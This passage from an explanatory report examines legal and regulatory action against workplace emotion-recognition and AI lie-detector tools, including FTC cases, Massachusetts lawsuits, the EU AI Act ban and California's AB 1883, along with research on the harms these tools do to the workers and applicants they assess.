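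Active Listening was an easy case to prove because the FTC had to show only that the companies collected no speech. It didn't have to address how speech might reveal what people intend to buy. Most of the products described in earlier sections do record a face or a voice, so a regulator would have to examine the inferences drawn from those recordings.

### A true figure about the wrong texts

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold software for detecting AI-written text. Its advertising went wrong, and advertising for a personality score could easily go wrong in the same way. Workado advertised an accuracy of 98.3% and said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other everyday writing.

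According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built its AI-text detector nor tested it on the kind of text its customers used. It used a free online model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. The students trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and included "academic" in its name. The 98.3% accuracy figure came from their tests on academic text. They also published results for other writing, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of AI-written texts.

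The FTC's press release gave the accuracy on general text as 53%, which confuses the last two figures. If both came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human ones, because the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. It would then wrongly flag about one human writer in 24, compared with half for the coin toss to which the complaint likens it. On the measure of separation used earlier for lie detectors, it would score about 1.8, compared with 0.2 for people judging lies. So the detector was much better than the FTC made it sound, though still far from 98.3% accurate on ordinary writing.

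A vendor could make the same mistake by advertising interview software as "90% accurate" in a brochure when the figure measures how well its personality model predicts strangers' impressions of YouTube clips.

The FTC charged that Workado's claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked evidence for it when it made the claim, so the FTC could win on either ground. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025) dates the final order to August 28, 2025. Workado may no longer advertise the accuracy of such products without "competent and reliable evidence", and had to email its customers about the settlement. The FTC's summary of the order mentions no payment.

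### The Massachusetts lie-detector suits

Massachusetts forbids employers to give lie-detector tests to workers or job applicants. Its law covers any device or written examination used for "purporting to assist in or enable the detection of deception", or for giving an opinion on somebody's honesty. Because of the word "purporting", the ban covers even tests that don't work. Job applications must also carry a notice of the ban, and applicants can sue for at least $500 per violation. *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024), by Jones Day, a law firm that represents employers, reports that nobody tried to enforce the notice requirement for nearly 40 years. Then, in April 2023, one law firm brought two proposed class actions against retailers. The plaintiff dropped the one against TJX within weeks.

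The other was against the pharmacy chain CVS. Brendan Baker applied for a supply-chain job there in January 2021, recorded a HireVue interview, and didn't get the job. His complaint, *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* (2023), quotes a claim on HireVue's blog that video interviews could let employers "scale your lie detection" and "screen out embellishers". It also lists interview questions about integrity and quotes HireVue's description of a conscientious employee as having "an innate sense of integrity and honor".

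Baker also alleged that HireVue used Affectiva's software to track anger, fear, smirks and other expressions. This part of his case was weaker because the slides he cited came from a 2016 event, and HireVue says it stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in early 2020, although CVS could have been using an older assessment.

In February 2024 the judge refused CVS's request to dismiss the claim about the missing notice, according to Bloomberg Law's *CVS Can’t Trim Worker Suit Over AI Use Under Lie Detector Law* (2024). Baker and CVS settled that July. Mealey's *Man, CVS Settle Claims Employment Interview Included Undisclosed AI Lie Detector* (2024) reports that the settlement covered only Baker's individual claims, and JD Supra's *Compliance Check* says its terms are confidential. No court decided whether the interview was a lie-detector test, and HireVue wasn't a defendant.

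Judges have since disagreed about similar claims, or at least about similar-looking ones:

- **JPMorgan.** In October 2025 a federal judge dismissed an applicant's claim that the bank's HireVue interview was a lie detector. Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal* explains that the applicant had shown only that an employer *could* use the interview to detect lies, and not that JPMorgan did. The judge sent the claim about the missing notice to a state court. At a hearing on the appeal in July 2026, the judges seemed doubtful that the tool broke the law, according to Cullen (2026), in *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law*.
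- **AT&T.** In February 2026 a judge threw out a suit that treated an instruction to answer honestly as a lie-detector test, as Manganis (2026) reports in *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*.
- **Amazon.** Two weeks later, another judge let a case go ahead over Amazon's Workstyle Assessment. The complaint quoted Amazon as saying it used the tool to spot "suspicious behavior" such as plagiarism and fabrications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker’s Lie Detector AI Claims* (2026).

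The results are consistent if what matters is the employer's purpose. A vendor's claims about catching liars can then become evidence against the employer who bought the product. Fisher Phillips, which represents employers, advises them to look for phrases such as "honesty scoring" in vendors' marketing and ask for changes. A vendor could make those changes without altering the software.

### Rulings on emotion and personality

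At least one regulator has ruled against the use of emotion-reading software. Every night, software at Budapest Bank searched recorded customer service calls for keywords and guessed how each caller had felt. It then ranked callers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied, and staff decided whom to call back. The bank also used the results to rate its call handlers, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*. The bank didn't tell customers about the analysis or give them a way to object.

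In February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined the bank about €650,000 and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions. In its summary in the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the authority notes that the results of such software are hard to confirm and may be biased. But it found violations of data protection rules, which the bank would also have broken by secretly using a perfectly accurate system.

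No regulator seems to have ruled on whether a product measures emotion or personality as its maker claims, the question EPIC raised in its 2019 complaint against HireVue. Under the reasonable-basis rule, the FTC could act against a vendor that had never checked its scores against any other evidence, without having to define anger.

Investors can also be victims of overselling, but their cases tend to depend on simpler facts. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American investment markets, charged the founder of Joonko, an AI recruitment start-up, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million. It alleged that she had lied about the company's customers and revenue and had shown a suspicious investor forged contracts and bank statements. The Commission could check these claims and documents against real records. A claim that software can find people with the right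 personality would have been much harder to check.

### What customers lose and why they seldom find out

Active Listening's customers lost the difference between what they paid and what an email list is worth. For a local business, such as an air-conditioning firm in Orlando, addresses in Ohio are worth little. PPC Land's *FTC orders Cox Media Group to pay $880,000* (2026) suggests that customers found the claims hard to judge because the sellers had plausible explanations, well-known brand names and exact percentages. A customer could have tested the claims by sending the same advert to an ordinary email list and comparing the sales. But an advert usually brings in some buyers, and without a comparison the firm can't tell whether they had been complaining about their air conditioning.

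Employers' losses are less visible. Suppose a company fills 20 jobs from 200 applicants, 85% of whom would do the work well enough. If its software ranks them at random, about 17 of the 20 recruits will work out. With structured interviews, at the correlation of 0.42 given earlier, about 19 would. Useless software therefore leaves the company with about two fewer good recruits, but its managers see nearly everyone doing fine, and luck alone often changes the number by one or two. To find out how the 180 rejected applicants would have done, managers would have to hire some low scorers on purpose, which few would volunteer to do.

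Customers don't learn much from one another either. Some software licences forbid them to publish performance tests without the vendor's permission, and disputes can end in confidential settlements, as Baker's did. A company that discovers it has spent years rejecting people based on a meaningless score also has good reason not to announce it.

Vague constructs protect vendors further. A customer could have checked whether addresses were within ten miles of Orlando. But if a recruit whom the software rated highly for "cultural fit" leaves after a month, the manager can decide that the job was unusually stressful or that the team has changed. Vague wording is also safer for the vendor in court, because a more precise claim about what a score means requires more evidence.

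Some customers may not mind if the product doesn't work. A recruiter with 20,000 applicants needs to reject most of them, and even a random ranking does that. She can also blame the score if a recruit turns out badly. A lottery would be cheaper and just as accurate as a random score, but she would have to tell the applicants she was using one. An event organiser can show sponsors an "engagement" figure to help sell next year's event, whether or not the figure measures anything. Such buyers would also struggle to sue for fraud, since they would have to show that they relied on the seller's claim and suffered a loss as a result.

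## Harm to the people assessed and the laws meant to prevent it

A recruiter who only needs a shorter list can tolerate a meaningless score. The applicants and employees being scored seldom chose the software, may not know it is running, and suffer most from its mistakes. There is less evidence about these people than about the software, and most of that evidence comes from surveys about imagined monitoring, interviews with a few people who have experienced it, and complaints that no court has decided.

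### What workers expect and describe

*Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 395 American adults. Of these, 289 came from a sample matched to the population by age, sex and race. The other 106 were people of colour, transgender or non-binary people, or people who had experienced mental illness. Participants first rated how comfortable they would be if an employer's software detected their emotional state from their words and voice, or from images of their face, for 14 purposes such as diagnosing mental illness early. They then described in their own words any benefits and risks they saw for themselves.

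| What participants raised | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Loss of privacy | 51% |
| Wrong conclusions about them | 36% |
| Unfair decisions about jobs, pay or promotion | 33% |
| No benefit to them at all | 32% |
| More support from an employer who knew how they were | 31% |
| Bias against groups such as women or disabled people | 16% |
| Earlier detection of a health problem | 16% |
| Changing their own behaviour to suit the software | 8% |
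| Less biased decisions | 3% |

These figures include only points that participants raised unprompted. Someone who didn't mention bias might still have said yes if asked about it, so most of the percentages are probably lower than a poll with direct questions would find. The scenarios all described possible benefits, which may have made participants more favourable, though some may also have alarmed them. Even so, about a third of participants could think of no benefit to themselves.

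One participant with a mental health condition wanted software that could spot a relapse of obsessive-compulsive disorder before they noticed it themselves. Others feared the same ability. A woman with several mental health conditions said she couldn't risk her employer finding out, because employers discriminate even when the law forbids it.

About 30 participants said they would put on an act for the software. One wrote, "I would fake a smile or otherwise try to fool the software". A disabled participant expected to spend a "massive amount of energy masking", even when alone in an office. Masking means imitating the behaviour expected of people without conditions such as autism. The participant thought this would ruin their productivity and that the software might flag them anyway. These are predictions, and people may behave differently once the software is in use.

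Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers for *Emotion AI at Work*, six of whom knew that software at their workplace inferred their inner states. One of the six, a customer service representative, said that when the software rated a call handler as not "perky enough", the handler got a message telling her to smile more and adding, "you got this!" Workers who knew about the monitoring said they couldn't see what it recorded or how managers used it, so they felt they had to sound positive all the time.

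Sociologists call this *emotional labour*, the work of producing or hiding feelings because a job requires it. Call centres demanded it long before they had AI, but a supervisor can't listen to every call. The California Federation of Labor Unions says that Verint software used on call handlers for the insurers MetLife and Humana sent supervisors a report of who had received the most suggestions (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1883*, 2026).

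Several of the people Roemmich and colleagues interviewed accepted that an employer could care about how they behaved towards customers, but not about how they felt. One social worker didn't mind staff surveys about feelings, because she could choose what to answer. A teacher objected even to software that correctly found she was happy, because she didn't see why anybody needed to know that. Some workers therefore object to the inference itself, whether or not it leads to a bad decision, though interviews with only 15 people can't show how common these views are.

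### A deaf applicant's complaint

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its partners complained to Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about HireVue and Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax. They acted for D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) says she had worked at Intuit for five tax seasons and earned a bonus every year. For the last three seasons she had helped lead a team of about 400 tax associates, and in 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to seasonal manager.

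The application included a HireVue interview with about a dozen video questions. D.K. asked for a human captioner. Intuit told her that HireVue's software had subtitles, but she couldn't find a way to turn them on and had to rely on her web browser's error-prone automatic captions. Intuit rejected her. A later email advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening". D.K. called this remark "deeply offensive" in an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma.

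The complaint describes two possible harms: D.K. may have misunderstood the questions because of the poor captions, and HireVue's software may have misinterpreted her answers. Only the second depends on whether software scored the interview. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". D.K. had inferred that an automated analysis produced her feedback from its return address and generic wording. That is weak evidence, since somebody at Intuit could have written it. Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. Neither agency appears to have published a decision.

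The complaint has a better-supported example of software failing D.K., though it is also an allegation. In her first year at Intuit, a program that checked whether she followed her scripts gave her low marks. She and her manager worked out that it wasn't recognizing her speech correctly. According to the complaint, Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat instead of fixing the program, even though customers had praised her work on the phone.

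The ACLU cites research in which several speech recognition systems got half the words wrong on average when transcribing deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. At that rate, if errors were independent, a five-word phrase would be transcribed correctly only 3% of the time. Software that scored such a transcript would be judging answers the applicant never gave, as myInterview did with the candidate who read German.

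### Unequal errors in reading faces

Emotion software has also made different mistakes about different groups. Lauren Rhue, an information systems researcher, ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services. Scientific American reports that Face++ labelled Black players angry twice as often as white players, and that Microsoft's service labelled Black players contemptuous three times as often when their expressions were ambiguous.

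In 2020, Carsten Schwemmer and colleagues found an even simpler failure when they tested Google's software on pictures of members of the US Congress. The researchers judged that 86% of the men and 91% of the women were smiling. The software applied the label "smile" to more than 90% of the women but fewer than 25% of the men. People can see whether someone in a photograph is smiling, so this error did not involve inferring a feeling.

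These services are now old, and newer ones may do better. Both studies also used public photographs rather than job interviews. But they show that a service can work well for most people and still be consistently wrong about some groups, so a particular applicant can't rely on a vendor's average accuracy.

### Harms that better software would not remove

Workers fear being correctly identified as well as being misjudged. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom are depressed, and buys software that correctly classifies 90% of both the depressed employees and the others. It identifies 45 of the depressed employees and wrongly flags 95 others. If the vendor raises the accuracy to 99%, the number wrongly flagged falls to about 10, but the employer now knows about nearly all 50 depressed employees, including some who had kept their condition private.

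So better accuracy reduces some harms and increases others:

| Harm | What causes it | Effect of better accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful rejection or suspicion | Errors | Reduces it |
| More errors for some groups | Errors that are more common for those groups | Reduces it only if accuracy improves for those groups |
| Loss of mental privacy | Correct inferences that people didn't agree to share | Increases it |
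| Pressure to display feelings | People believe that the score affects them | Little or none, and may increase it |

Pressure to display feelings is an unusual harm because it doesn't depend on whether the software works. A call handler who believes a program is judging her cheerfulness will try to sound cheerful even if the program's scores are random. Random scores would barely reduce her mental privacy, but her employer might treat them as facts about her.

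Critics disagree about which harms matter more partly because they disagree about what the software can do. Barrett, who doubts that it can read emotions from faces, warns mainly about wrong inferences. Ekman, who believes that expressions do reveal emotions, now considers emotion recognition a serious threat to privacy, according to Scientific American. Both concerns make sense, because users will misjudge people if a product can't read them and will learn things those people wanted to keep private if it can.

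Other critics object to the balance of power between employers and workers, however accurate the products are. Corvite and colleagues argue that some harms would persist even if developers fixed the errors and bias. One of their participants, a full-time employee, called consent at work "largely illusory" because employers already have so much control. Roemmich and colleagues recommend refusing the technology because they think neither technical fixes nor policy can prevent many of its harms.

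If errors are the main problem, the obvious remedy is to make vendors prove that their products work for each group of people they will be used on, and to let applicants correct mistakes or ask for another kind of assessment. This would keep most of the products described in earlier sections off the market, but it would not protect workers from any product that became accurate. It could also encourage more monitoring, because vendors often try to fix bias by collecting more recordings of the people their software misjudges.

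If mental privacy is the main problem, proving that a tool is accurate does not solve it, and lawmakers have to decide who may make such inferences. A complete ban would also block uses that people want, such as warnings of a relapse. A narrower rule could let employees use such a tool but forbid employers to see the results. This would protect employees' privacy better than it would protect them from errors, since a false warning can frighten an employee even if no one else sees it.

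### The EU's ban

The EU's AI Act forbids companies to sell or use AI systems to "infer emotions of a natural person in the areas of workplace and education institutions". The ban, in Article 5(1)(f), exempts systems intended "for medical or safety reasons". It has applied since February 2, 2025. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025) mistakenly gives the date as August 1, 2024, when the Act as a whole entered into force. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

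The Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give its reasons, use both kinds of argument. Recital 44 raises serious concerns about the scientific basis for inferring emotions, because expressions vary between cultures, between situations and even within one person. It lists the main shortcomings as "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Barrett and colleagues used the same criteria in their 2019 review. The recital adds that these systems can discriminate and intrude on people's rights, and that workers and students have less power than the institutions judging them. The last two reasons would still hold if the science improved, and the ban has no exception for a product that passes a validation study.

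In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the ban. They aren't binding, and only the EU's courts can settle what the ban means, but regulators and companies will probably follow them. Under the guidelines, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about someone's body or behaviour, such as the face, voice, posture or typing rhythm.

| Use | Position under the guidelines |
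| --- | --- |
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger by voice or webcam | Banned |
| Software infers an applicant's emotions during recruitment | Banned |
| A school infers pupils' interest from their faces | Banned |
| An employer monitors staff for stress, burnout or depression | Banned, since the medical exception doesn't cover general monitoring |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger | Outside this ban |
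| Software infers mood from the wording of emails | Outside, because it uses no biometric data |
| A camera detects that a driver is tired | Outside, because tiredness is a physical state |
| Software records a smile but infers nothing from it | Outside, because a smile is not itself an emotion |

Under the guidelines, the exceptions are narrow. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so a shop can't use the safety exception to justify reading its cashiers' emotions to prevent theft. The medical exception is meant for uses such as medical devices.

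The European ban would prohibit Budapest Bank from using its software to infer employees' emotions from their voices, but it would still allow the bank to rank customers by how angry they sounded, subject to data protection law. Nazanin Andalibi, who co-authored both worker studies, calls the ban imperfect but "a step in the right direction", according to the University of Michigan School of Information, and wants the United States to do better.

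### Personality scores, borders and police

The ban covers emotions but not personality. A product that scores applicants' conscientiousness from video can stay on the European market, because the Act classes recruitment software as "high-risk", which means legal but subject to extra rules. This gives vendors a reason to rename their scores. A dashboard is more likely to escape the ban if it describes an applicant as low in "emotional stability" rather than "anxious", even if the software responds to the same trembling voice.

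The high-risk rules require a provider to manage risks, keep technical records, allow human oversight, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which it must declare in the instructions. The provider must also examine its data for bias and state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. That last duty could be valuable because it should force the provider to say whether its labels are questionnaire answers or strangers' impressions. But the word "accuracy" doesn't by itself require comparison with an independent measure of the trait. Unless technical standards or regulators demand more, a provider might declare only how closely its product's output matches the provider's own labels.

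The Act also classes "polygraphs and similar tools" as high-risk rather than banning them when they are used by or for authorities in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. A system like iBorderCtrl could therefore be legal if it met the requirements and another law allowed its use, since under the recitals high-risk status doesn't itself make a tool lawful. The Act separately bans crime predictions about a person that are based solely on profiling or personality traits. The workplace ban on emotion recognition protects border officers but not the travellers they question.

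The border exemption is hard to reconcile with the recital's reasoning. Expressions are no more reliable at a border than in an office, and an asylum seeker has even less power than an employee. Borders were exempted because governments wanted to keep the option of using these systems themselves. The exemption should especially worry anyone who thinks error is the main harm, because so few travellers are guilty that false flags could easily outnumber correct ones.

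The high-risk rules don't yet protect applicants or travellers. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and border control. The delay doesn't affect the ban on inferring emotions at work.

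### California's AB 1883

On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883, which restricts emotion monitoring in California's workplaces. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). The law bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state" (CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026). It also bars them from using these tools to collect *neural data*, meaning measurements of nervous system activity, such as brainwaves from a headband. The law covers private companies and public bodies, including cities and state universities.

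The Californian law covers more than the predictions from biometric data described in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). It defines a surveillance tool as anything that collects employees' data, communications or behaviour other than by a person watching directly. Software that infers anger from office chat messages therefore seems to be illegal in California, although the EU's guidelines leave it outside the European ban. But the Californian law protects "employees", defined as people an employer employs, and doesn't mention job applicants, so an emotion score in a video interview, which is banned in Europe, may well remain legal in California.

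The law exempts some work on aircraft and on products for national security, military, space or defence purposes, but only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract. The law is less clear about safety. It doesn't stop employers from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Barnes & Thornburg read this as allowing safety tools only if they don't infer emotions or collect neural data, but it could also be read as allowing any tool that ensures safety. The SmartCap, a headband that measures fatigue from brainwaves and is sold to mining companies, might be illegal on the first reading and legal on the second. An April draft explicitly ruled out the second reading, but the final text doesn't.

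An employer who breaks the law may have to pay up to $500 per violation. Barnes & Thornburg point out that the total depends on what counts as one violation. If a call centre monitors 200 people, the maximum would be $100,000 when counting one violation per employee, but $5 million after 50 shifts when counting one per employee per shift.

Trade groups disagree about whether employees can sue. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) says they can, but the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* says that Senate amendments removed that right. The final text supports the Hospital Association's reading, because it gives enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, although one clause, apparently left over from an earlier version, still mentions an employee recovering a penalty.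 An employee who suspects that software is reading her mood will probably have to persuade an official to investigate.

### Industry's objections

Most of the recorded objections to AB 1883 concern earlier drafts, which would also have restricted facial recognition, inferences from gait, and tools that identify workers taking part in protected activities such as organising. In April 2026 business groups including TechNet and the California Grocers Association argued that a security camera can't switch itself off during a strike. They also wanted to keep software that detects shouting or calls for help, unsafe driving, or inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Cities and counties feared that courts would read the bill as banning ID badges and ordinary cameras. They also said that some technologies "conjure images from science fiction", to which the Assembly committee replied that companies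 were already selling those technologies.

Lawmakers addressed many of these objections by narrowing the bill to emotions and neural data, and by replacing "worker", which had included independent contractors, with "employee". The Farm Bureau still complained in September that the bill severely restricted productivity and access monitoring. The final text seems to contain no such restriction, and employers could still count keystrokes or log who opens a door.

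The objection about shouting is more serious because the law doesn't specify whether aggression is an emotional state. A program that alerts a guard to a loud voice doesn't need to infer anger, so it should be legal, but a vendor may train and sell the same program as an "aggression detector". The EU's recitals are clearer and allow systems to detect a raised voice or a frown as long as nobody uses them to infer an emotion. Employers who want safety alerts could avoid much of the risk by buying software that reports only the sound or movement.

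### Lie detectors in American workplaces

The United States restricted lie detectors at work long before it had laws on AI. By the late 1970s, employers widely used polygraphs and voice stress analysers, according to Roemmich and colleagues. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest that an employee or applicant take a lie-detector test, or to punish anyone for refusing. The ban covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar devices used to give an opinion on a person's honesty.

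The Act exempts federal, state and local governments as employers, so it doesn't stop the Pentagon from testing its own staff. Private employers may use polygraphs in a few cases, such as hiring armed guards or people who will handle controlled drugs, or investigating a theft when they have reasonable suspicion of a particular employee. The exemptions for private employers cover only polygraphs, so a security company that may lawfully give an applicant a polygraph test still can't use a voice stress analyser.

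Software that infers honesty from an applicant's voice or eyes looks much like a "similar device". Federal regulations, however, exclude written and oral "honesty" tests, including machine-scored ones, so a chatbot that asks about theft and scores the answers might be legal under federal law but not in Massachusetts, whose law also covers written tests. Software that analyses both words and tone in a video interview is harder to classify, and a court would probably look at whether the employer used it to judge honesty.

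### Proof or prohibition

Most of these laws either forbid a use without asking for evidence or ask for evidence that falls short of validity.

| Law | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| EU ban on inferring emotions | Forbids the use at work and in education, however good the evidence, apart from the medical and safety exceptions |
| EU high-risk rules | Will require records, testing and declared accuracy, but don't clearly require an independent measure of the trait |
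| AB 1883 | Forbids employers to infer employees' emotions, however good the evidence |
| Employee Polygraph Protection Act | Forbids most private use; the exemptions don't depend on proof that the test works |
| New York City's law on hiring software | Requires an audit for bias and notice to candidates, but no proof that scores predict anything |
| US discrimination law | Can require an employer to justify a test that screens out a protected group |

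American discrimination law comes closest to requiring that these tests be valid, but only after harm has occurred. If a test screens out applicants because of a disability, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires the employer to show that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. A similar rule applies when a test disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex. Employers can be liable even if a vendor built the software. HR Dive reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has withdrawn its guidance on AI, although the underlying laws still apply.

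These rules, like the audit of HireVue, might never catch a test that is equally useless for everyone. Applicants also usually don't know enough to complain. Even D.K., who received written feedback, had to guess whether software had scored her.
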